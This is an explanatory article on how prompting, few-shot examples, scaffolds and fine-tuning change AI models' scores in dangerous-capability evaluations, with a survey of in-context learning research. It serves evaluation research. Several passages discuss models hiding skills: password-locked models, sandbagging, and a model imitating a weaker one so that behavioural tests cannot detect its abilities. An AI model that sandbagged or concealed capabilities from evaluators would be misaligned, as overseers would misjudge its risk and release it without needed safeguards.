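# Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Elicitation in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Models

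## What a dangerous-capability test measures, and why the prompt matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would help cause serious harm, for example in biology, cyber attack or autonomous operation. Most of the models tested are large language models, which take in text, called the prompt, and produce an answer or a continuation. The same model can score very differently on the same test depending on what the prompt contains, which tools the tester connects and whether the tester trains the model further beforehand. Adjusting these factors to get the best performance from a trained model is called elicitation. Two of the simplest methods are the zero-shot prompt, which states the task without solved examples, and the few-shot prompt, which includes a few.

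### Thresholds, domains and types of test

Developers test their own models before release, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test them independently. Both need a reference point for their scores. Google DeepMind uses a capability threshold, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes as a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. A model that reaches the threshold needs extra safeguards, and its developer may have to delay or restrict the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

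For example, under the definition OpenAI published before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names Astra as the company's first model at this level. Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach this level, it encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored every internal use of it with tools, and paused work that did not yet comply.

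Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

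AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists chemical and biological misuse and cyber offence among its top priorities, along with autonomous operation and effects on people such as manipulation. Developers add the automation of AI research. In several of these domains, testers cannot use the dangerous task itself. For example, a developer cannot let an amateur build a pathogen to see whether a model helps. Testers instead use safe substitutes, which *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, calls proxy tasks.

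Proxy tasks are mainly of two types, question sets and agent tasks. A question set contains multiple-choice or open questions. Testers mark the answers against a key or, for open questions, have a second model mark them using an expert's marking scheme. In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools. The agent tasks AISI uses are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. Testers also use slower methods, such as sessions with domain experts and controlled trials of whether people do a task better with the model than without it. AISI runs the automated tests first and uses the results to decide when to spend weeks on the slower methods. It warns against making strong claims from automated results alone.

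### One task under five conditions

A question about a train timetable is enough to show what testers vary.

| Condition | What the tester does, and what follows |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The prompt reads: "A train leaves at 21:50 and the journey takes 3 hours 25 minutes. When does it arrive?" |
| Few-shot | The prompt first gives two solved cases: "Leaves 08:40, takes 1 hour 30 minutes: arrives 10:10. Leaves 22:20, takes 4 hours 5 minutes: arrives 02:25." The 21:50 question follows. |
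| Chain of thought | The prompt adds: "Work through it step by step." The model writes that 21:50 plus 3 hours is 00:50, that another 25 minutes makes 01:15, and then gives its answer. |
| Scaffold | A program around the model lets it run code. The model writes a line of time arithmetic, the program runs it and returns 01:15, and the model reports the result. |
| Fine-tuning | The tester first trains the model on several hundred timetable questions with correct answers, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The tester then uses the bare question. |

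Evaluators can combine these conditions. For example, the solved cases can include written reasoning, and a fine-tuned model can work inside a scaffold. Of the five, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. "Zero-shot" no longer implies that the model answers without working through the problem, because reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought and do so even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

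Elicitation includes all of this, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. It also cites research that equates the gains from elicitation, which is done after training, with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

### Shots are not attempts

"Shots" are examples that the model sees before it answers. "Attempts" are answers that the tester draws from the model for one question. Reports of results sometimes make it hard to tell a five-shot test with one attempt from a zero-shot test with five attempts, although the two tests have little in common.

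Giving a model more attempts raises its score even if its chance of success on each attempt stays the same. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.3$ and five attempts, this is about 83%. Whether the higher score reflects a real ability depends on the task. With exploits it does, because an attacker can run five candidates and keep the one that works. But on a four-option question, blind guessing finds the right option at least once in four attempts 68% of the time, and someone who does not know the answer cannot tell which attempt was right.

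*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which both a new scaffold and extra attempts raised a model's score. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. When Project Naptime put the same model into a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several. Shah and colleagues cite an improvement of "up to 20x" for this work, which presumably includes the extra attempts, since it matches the ratio of 100 to 5. On one attempt, the improvement is about 14x. Most of the gain clearly came from the scaffold, but a reader can't tell that from the 20x figure alone.

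### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a usable, if informal, way to decide whether a capability that appears only under a better prompt is really the model's own. The paper studies models trained to hide a skill until a password appears in the prompt. Under its definitions, a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

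Their example is translating single words from French into English. A prompt can reasonably tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't reasonably include a French-English dictionary, because the model could then look up every word and a good score would measure its ability to use a dictionary.

Few-shot prompts fall somewhere between these two. Three solved translations show the model what form the answer should take but supply almost none of the vocabulary, while three thousand start to supply the vocabulary as well. Greenblatt and colleagues don't set a cutoff within this range, and there is probably no general one, because it depends on how much of the tested knowledge or skill the examples supply. Their definition also deliberately excludes anything a model could do only after fine-tuning. That fits a model whose users can only send it prompts, but it is too narrow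 for a model whose weights are public or stolen.

A model has a capability in this sense if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform the task. A tester can prove this by finding one prompt that works, but to disprove it they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden when a working prompt exists but the developer does not know it.

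This is the main reason a test can show that a capability is present but cannot by itself show that it is absent. Barnett and Thiergart describe test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. They point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have fully elicited a model's capabilities, and that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. Even the lower bound holds strictly only for tasks like those in the test, because a real attack is not a random sample of test questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, goes further and treats a capability claim that omits its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration.

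More work on the prompt does not always reveal what a model can do. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that part of the problem lies with the evaluator. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator can draw can ignore some of them and answer as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test can detect it, however good the prompts are. Exact imitation is difficult, and Mahran accepts that a sharper evaluator can catch imperfect versions. Still, he seems right to conclude that a safety argument that infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates.

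Barnett and Thiergart note that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get a model to do, not everything it could conceivably do. If testers make a serious effort to elicit a dangerous capability and fail, that is some evidence that others with similar skill and resources would fail too. This argument is much less reassuring for a model that might act on its own against its developers' wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester had found.

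### Inability and refusal

A model can also fail a question because it declines to answer. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually includes training to refuse harmful requests, and most marking schemes give zero for both refusals and wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 42%, although it was right on 60% of the questions it answered. Discarding the refused questions does not fix the score, because they are probably the more dangerous ones and may well be harder or easier than the rest.

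For this reason, testers use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. AISI asks developers for access to both this model and the version they intend to release, and for the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune. Refusal is also a weak basis for claiming that a model is safe. Shah and colleagues point to evidence that anyone with access to a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

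Two results from Anthropic show what testing a helpful-only version separately adds. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous influence campaign, while the fully trained model refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model could run one. In September the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

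Removing refusals still does not guarantee that a model will try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A helpful-only model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately answers every question badly, would have the capability under that definition but fail the test.

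### A threshold between two scores

In a hypothetical case, a developer will add safeguards if its model scores above 50% on a set of biology questions. *Safety Cases* uses a similar threshold as an illustration. The set is large enough that chance variation is negligible. Testers give the helpful-only version the questions alone and it scores 44%, so the developer prepares to release the model without the safeguards. A second team then gives it the same questions with five solved examples in the prompt and room for a chain of thought, and it scores 56%.

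The elicitation gap is the difference between the score under a stated baseline prompt and the score under the best elicitation tried on the same tasks. Here it is 12 percentage points, and the threshold falls between the two scores. The same model scores 44% with a bare question and 56% with five examples in the prompt. Anyone who can write five examples can get the higher score, so that is the one to compare with the threshold.

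That holds only if the second team worked fairly. If its five examples contained facts that the test questions ask for, it has supplied some of the knowledge being tested. If it tried fifty prompts on the test questions and kept the best one, some of the gain is luck and would not carry over to new questions. AISI guards against this kind of overestimate by developing its prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and measuring on another.

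Underestimating a model's capabilities is harder to correct than overestimating them. A developer that underestimates its model releases it without the safeguards it needs, and may learn of the error only when someone finds a better elicitation technique or uses the model to cause harm. If the weights are public by then, the developer cannot recall them. A developer that overestimates its model delays a useful product, restricts it to vetted customers or blocks legitimate work. Anthropic, for instance, acknowledges that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, will block some benign uses out of caution. Users notice such errors and complain, and the developer can loosen the safeguards later.

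A simple calculation shows how far the difference can move a decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is truly above the threshold, $L$ the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and $C$ the cost of safeguards on a model that did not need them. If the safeguards work, they are the better choice whenever $pL > (1-p)C$, that is, whenever

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If $L$ is 19 times $C$, safeguards are worth having once $p$ exceeds 5%. Going without them therefore requires at least 95% confidence that the model is below the line, which a zero-shot score six points under it would hardly justify.

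Elicitation needs a limit, because some further effort would always raise the score a little. Shah and colleagues use the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out as their standard. They think routinely exceeding that effort is probably too conservative, and they leave open how much elicitation a given test needs. AISI likewise matches the effort to the person in the threat scenario. It uses prompts that imitate a novice's when the concern is an inexperienced user, and specialised elicitation when the concern is a well-resourced attacker.

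## What worked examples in a prompt do

In the hypothetical biology test above, five solved examples and room for a chain of thought raised a model's score from 44% to 56%. Whether the model could already do what earned those extra points depends partly on what the examples contributed. Researchers use the term in-context learning when the content of a prompt changes a model's behaviour but not its weights. Often the model already knows the task, even though the term suggests that it learns the task from the examples. A solved example can help in four ways.

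Worked examples can show the model the answer format. Given "Capital of Peru: LIMA. Capital of Kenya: NAIROBI. Capital of Norway:", a model that knows the answer will write "OSLO". Without the examples, it might write a sentence about Oslo, which a marking program that looks for an exact match would count as wrong.

An example can also show which task the tester wants, among those the model can already do. The prompt "early:" could call for a definition, a translation or a synonym. After "cold: hot. tall: short. early:", the model writes "late". It could already produce opposites, and the examples only showed that the tester wanted one.

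Examples can teach a model a new input-output rule. In the prompt "sofa: zib. cloud: dax. kettle: zib. river: dax. pillow:", "zib" stands for things found indoors and "dax" for things found outdoors. The model can already tell indoor things from outdoor things, but it can learn which invented word goes with which group only from the prompt.

Finally, an example can supply a fact the model lacks. A prompt might contain the solved question "Where are the library's gardening books? On shelf 14, just above the cookery books", followed by the new question "Which books are just below shelf 14?" Without the solved question, even a very capable model could only guess.

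Most real prompts do several of these things at once, so a higher score does not show which of them mattered. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers designed experiments that separate their effects.

### Learning a task or locating it

Few-shot prompting became a standard way to test language models after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict text, with 175 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The researchers tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On average, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Despite the paper's title, a footnote leaves open whether the model learns new tasks from the examples or recognises patterns from its training.

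Brown and colleagues' results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, show how much the prompt's format can matter. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. They point out that nothing tells a text predictor to end the passage after one more word, so it also gives some probability to longer continuations. Their few-shot prompt turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and after several solved blanks the model could infer that the answer was exactly one word. One solved blank was not enough, perhaps because the models needed several to recognise the pattern. The few-shot prompt cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

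The zero-shot test used the plain passage and only the other two used blanks, so the fall from 76.2% to 72.5% reflects both a change of format and the addition of one example. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) also points out that, by OpenAI's own estimate, 57% of the test items appeared in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues judged that this overlap had a negligible effect on the score, and any effect would probably have raised all three scores.

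GPT-3 scored 14.4% on WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, with no examples in the prompt and 41.5% with several. The examples were other questions drawn at random, so they probably contained few of the answers. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. If so, the zero-shot score reflected only about a third of the knowledge the model could produce once it had seen the style. On TriviaQA, another factual test, the score rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%.

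Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples often only locate a task the model has already learned. They tested French-to-English translation because a handful of sentence pairs are too few to teach French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The table gives their results for a GPT-3 model that they believed had 13 billion parameters.

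| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the names of the languages, each followed by a colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Rewriting the instruction improved the score more than adding ten examples to the original. With the colon format, a single example made the translations worse. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its meaning into the next translation. A tester who always includes one example can therefore underestimate a model.

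The evidence is thin, since it covers one task in detail and the attempt to reproduce OpenAI's scores only partly succeeded. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, which is better than any score in the table. The experiment shows that a good instruction can replace many examples, but adding examples to a good instruction may still improve results.

### Random, reversed and invented labels

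If examples only help a model identify a task it already knows, incorrect answers in them should do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 datasets of multiple-choice and classification questions, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The study used six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and two methods of obtaining answers from each. Each prompt contained 16 examples with either correct or randomly chosen labels.

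Random labels cost between 0 and 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models generally still did much better than with no examples. Other changes hurt more:

- Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most setups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text.
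- Listing only the texts or only the labels, instead of pairs, removed the benefit or made the score worse than with no examples.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly used the format, the set of possible labels and the kind of text. They argued that the models were not learning new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They also reported exceptions, and the largest was a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial news sentences.

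Random labels are a fairly mild test, because with two options half the labels are correct by chance. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, so that the examples called good reviews negative and bad ones positive. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a score well below 50% shows that a model followed the reversed examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six tests. Small models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 fell to about chance but not below it.

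In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the models could learn what each label meant only from the examples. Accuracy fell a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored no better than chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

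Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two processes names. In *task recognition*, the model works out which known task it faces from the texts and labels it sees, without using the information about which label goes with which text. Formally, if $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example texts and labels, $x_{\text{test}}$ is the test question and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, its prediction $y$ satisfies

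$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

In *task learning*, the model picks up a new mapping from the pairs themselves, so shuffling the labels would change its answer.

To measure recognition and learning separately, Pan and colleagues ran three model families on 16 classification datasets. Prompts with random labels allowed only recognition. Prompts with numbers as labels and no description of the task required learning, and prompts with correct labels in plain English allowed both. Even the smallest models showed recognition, with a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 beating chance by about 10 points after eight examples. Recognition did not improve with model size or more examples, but learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary numbers as labels as it did with the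 correct English ones.

This largely explains the earlier result. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples, and in that range correct labels work only slightly better than random ones. The difference is greater with larger models and more examples.

Sorting reviews into "foo" and "bar" is still an easy kind of learning, because the model can already tell good reviews from bad ones. Pan and colleagues concede that it could be an advanced form of recognition. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore used a test that no model could have seen in training. Models read private messages between two of the paper's authors and had to identify who wrote each one. Nearly every model tested beat chance, and larger ones did better. The models may have learned in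 training how writing styles differ in general, but they could learn these two people's styles only from the prompt.

Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label experiment and measured how much probability the model gave to the correct label. The largest model they tested, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. This may not show up in accuracy alone, since a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it.

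With reversed labels, the models gave the reversed answer more often than chance, but they were less certain than with normal labels, and the curves flattened before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped only at first. So large models do not completely override what they learned in training.

Later work supports the distinction between task recognition and task learning but leaves the role of model size less clear. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two compete during training on text, and that in-context learning is weaker when they compete more strongly. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to separate sets of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text.

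*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) states in its title that small models "cannot flip their labels", but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters benefited from examples with reversed labels. These findings may be compatible. Without examples, a model gives normal answers and scores badly against a reversed answer key, so examples can raise its score a good deal just by making it unsure, without teaching it to reverse the labels.

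Post-training also affects how a model uses examples. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but worse at following reversed ones. Scored against the original labels, its accuracy never fell below the level of guessing, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. When the required answers go against a model's training, fine-tuning may work better than examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone did very poorly on a reversed version of a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to its start, and that fine-tuning did much better.

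### Order, choice and formatting

The order of the examples in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labelled film reviews in a prompt and tried all 24 orders. With some orders a model classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly, and with others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label.

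The study found no order of examples that worked well in general. One order scored 88.7% with a version of GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next smaller version. The rankings of the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05 between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Adding examples raised the average score, but scores still varied widely between orders.

Part of the reason may be that later examples influence the model more. Kossen and colleagues gave models examples with normal labels followed by an equal number with reversed labels, then repeated the test with the reversed labels first. In both cases the models leaned towards whichever labelling came last. The choice of examples matters too, but *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effects of choice and order in controlled experiments and reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order.

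Formatting has a similar effect. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a word like "Answer". For each of 53 tasks they tried 10 formats and computed the spread, which is the score $m$ under the best format minus the score under the worst:

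$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i).$$

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The true spreads are probably wider, since only 10 formats were sampled per task. GPT-3.5, tested separately with more formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Prompt format also affects comparisons between models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least two points. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats instead of a single score. For a dangerous-capability test, the top of the range matters most, provided the format that produced it scores similarly on new questions.

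Lu and colleagues describe a way to choose the order of the worked examples without using any test answers. The model writes its own sample inputs, and the tester picks the order under which the model's predicted labels for those inputs are most evenly balanced. For the largest GPT-2 model, this raised average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits tests with a few fixed labels, but it is not clear how it would work for open-ended questions.

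It is only partly known whether newer models are less sensitive. In Lu and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the standard deviation across prompts was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest version. For the largest version, it was still 7.3 points on the harder task of telling opinions from factual statements. Sclar and colleagues found that neither size nor instruction training removed the effect of formatting, and *Order Matters* still found order significant in 2025.

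The ranges from 2021 and 2023 were measured on models that predate reasoning models, so they are poor estimates for the systems that developers test now. A model that follows clear formatting instructions probably needs fewer hints from examples. But GPT-3.5 was also trained to follow instructions, and its score on one task still varied by 56 points. Testers would do better to measure this variation on each new model than to assume it has disappeared.

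### Revealing a capability and supplying one

When examples help by showing the format or identifying the task, they reveal a capability the model already had. GPT-3's gain on WebQuestions is probably of this kind. Under the definition from Greenblatt and colleagues given above, a prompt whose examples do only this is reasonable, and the higher score is the better measure of what the model can do.

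Examples that supply facts may add a capability, as thousands of solved translations would. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tests prompts of this kind on languages with little training text, using up to about a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Translation improved at first but levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 66,000 tokens, and some models became much worse near the maximum length. Adding material to a prompt therefore does not always strengthen elicitation.

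The same issue arises with dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed hazardous texts from its models' training data and found that the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. Such a model could fail a test from memory but pass it with the right documents in the prompt. The low score describes how much the model would help someone who has no other resources, and the high score describes how much it would help someone who also has the documents or a search tool that finds them. Either score can be the right one for a given threat, as long as the tester reports what the prompt contained.

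Examples that teach a rule are harder to classify, because the model that told two people's messages apart needed both its existing ability to recognise style and the labelled messages. For a misuse test, a practical criterion is whether the person in the threat scenario could have written the examples. If a novice could label 16 cases correctly, the score shows what a novice could get from the model. When the labelling requires a specialist, some of the skill comes from that specialist, and the score overstates what the model would do for anyone else.

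Testers can vary the examples to estimate how much of a gain comes from their format, their subject, and the facts they contain. Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of chemistry questions with a bare prompt and 55% with five solved chemistry examples. It scores 50% with five solved history questions in the same format, and 52% with five chemistry examples that share no facts with the test. Then about 10 of the 15 points come from the format and 2 from seeing the subject or its rules. The last 3 may come from facts in the original examples, and the tester should not count those points when the threat scenario is a user who lacks those facts.

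Examples with deliberately wrong answers would be a poor control here, even though Min and colleagues found that they did little harm to performance. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a large model may copy the errors, which would lower its score for a reason unrelated to its knowledge of chemistry.

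## Why prompts can adapt a model, and what they cannot reach

A base model can learn a labelling rule from sixteen worked examples while its weights stay fixed, even though nobody trains it specifically to do so. A prominent explanation is that training on varied text is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it learns a new one quickly. In memory-based meta-learning, the adaptation happens in the model's internal state, whereas gradient-based methods such as MAML adapt by updating weights. The theory gives exact results for predictors of coin flips, and it implies that ordinary prompts cannot reach some targets. Researchers disagree about how well it describes large language models.

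### Training a network to adapt

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training as a loop of four steps:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Pick a task at random. In the coin version, this means picking a coin with a random bias, which is its probability of landing heads.
3. Generate a sequence from the task, such as 100 flips of that coin.
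4. Adjust the weights slightly, so that the network would have predicted the sequence better.

The loop then starts again with a new coin. The network never receives the bias, and the reset erases its memory of the previous coin, so it can reduce its average error only by using the early flips of each sequence to predict the later ones. Over many rounds, the weights come to encode a procedure for estimating the bias of any coin. The trainer can then freeze the weights, and the network will still adapt to a new coin because its memory changes with every flip.

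Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write one step of such a network as

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1}).$$

The weights determine the function $f$, which takes the last observation $x_{t-1}$ and the old memory $m_{t-1}$ and returns a prediction $\pi_t$ and a new memory $m_t$. To predict a coin, the memory needs to hold only the number of heads and the number of tails so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward, on sequences of ten flips. When they plotted its memory states, they found nearly the same grid as for a hand-written program that counts heads and tails, although nobody had told the network to count.

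The idea is older than language models. Ortega and colleagues cite Hochreiter and colleagues (2001) as early work in which one learning system gradually improves another. They also cite Santoro and colleagues (2016) and Duan and colleagues (2016), whose method is called RL², for training networks with memory to learn an entire learning procedure. In their example, an agent trained on one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on many learns how to explore a new one.

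### What the trained network computes

Let $\tau$ stand for a task, $P(\tau)$ for how often training picks it, and $P(x_{1:N}\mid\tau)$ for the probability that it generates the sequence $x_{1:N}$. The network sees sequences but not tasks, so from its side the data come from a mixture over all of them:

$$\xi(x_{1:N}) = \int P(x_{1:N}\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The best possible prediction of the next item, given the items so far, is

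$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau, \qquad P(\tau\mid x_{<n}) \propto P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)\,P(\tau).$$

The predictor takes a weighted average of the predictions for each task. The weight on each task, called the posterior, is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by how well it explains the context so far. A prompt works by changing these posterior weights, without changing the network's own weights.

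Training pushes the network towards this formula because of how it measures error. The log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. If $\pi_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, its expected loss exceeds that of the mixture by

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \pi_\theta(x_{1:N})] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi(x_{1:N})] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \ge 0.$$

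The right-hand side is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is zero only when $\pi_\theta = \xi$. Minimising the loss therefore moves the network towards the Bayesian answer, even though the network never computes an integral.

According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a model can match the ideal predictor only if some setting of its weights can represent that predictor and training finds that setting. Both conditions can hold for small problems. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) reports that meta-trained recurrent networks became almost indistinguishable from ideal Bayesian agents.

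### The coin example

Suppose training draws every bias between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The ideal predictor then has a simple form. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, it gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

With no prompt, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. After ten flips with two heads, it is 3/12, or 0.25. If the coin's true bias is $p$ and the prediction is $q$, the expected excess loss on the next flip is $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For a coin with a bias of 0.2, the results are as follows.

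| Prompt | Predicted chance of heads | Excess loss on the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.193 nats |
| 10 flips, 2 heads | 0.25 | 0.007 nats |
| 100 flips, 20 heads | 0.206 | 0.0001 nats |

Ten flips remove about 96% of the excess loss. The 0.193 also measures how quickly evidence builds up. If the only candidates are a coin with a bias of 0.2 and a fair coin, each flip of the 0.2 coin multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.193}$ in a typical run. Ten flips with two heads multiply those odds by about 7, and fifty flips with ten heads multiply them by about 15,000.

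A good prompt has to make the next prediction correct and provide enough evidence to keep later predictions accurate. Three tails in a row happen to give a predicted probability of heads of exactly 1/5, which is right for this coin. But three flips are weak evidence, so a head on the next flip would raise the prediction to 0.33. After 100 flips with 20 heads, another head would raise it only to 0.214, because the longer prompt has already established which coin this is.

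### From coins to text

Pretraining on text resembles the same loop, though it has no explicit task sampler. The choice of document picks a task, the start of the document resets the context, the text is the sequence, and the trainer updates the weights to predict it better. Genewein and colleagues describe large models as *implicitly* meta-trained in this way, and cite Chan and colleagues (2022), who argue that natural language has the statistical properties that implicit meta-training needs.

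Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can happen even with a single unbroken stream of data. A predictor with a finite memory must repeatedly return to some memory state. Each return acts as a reset, and the data that follow act as a sequence from a new task. The researchers add that developers cannot easily control what a network learns this way.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of this explanation for language. In its model, each document has a hidden concept that governs how one word follows another. Biographies, for instance, often move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict biographies well, a network has to infer from the first few sentences that the document is a biography. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", it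 can use the same inference to continue with "Polish".

Such a prompt is unusual text, since real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each jump is weak evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps take away. They also showed that error falls as the examples get longer, so the inputs help as well as the labels. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels did little harm.

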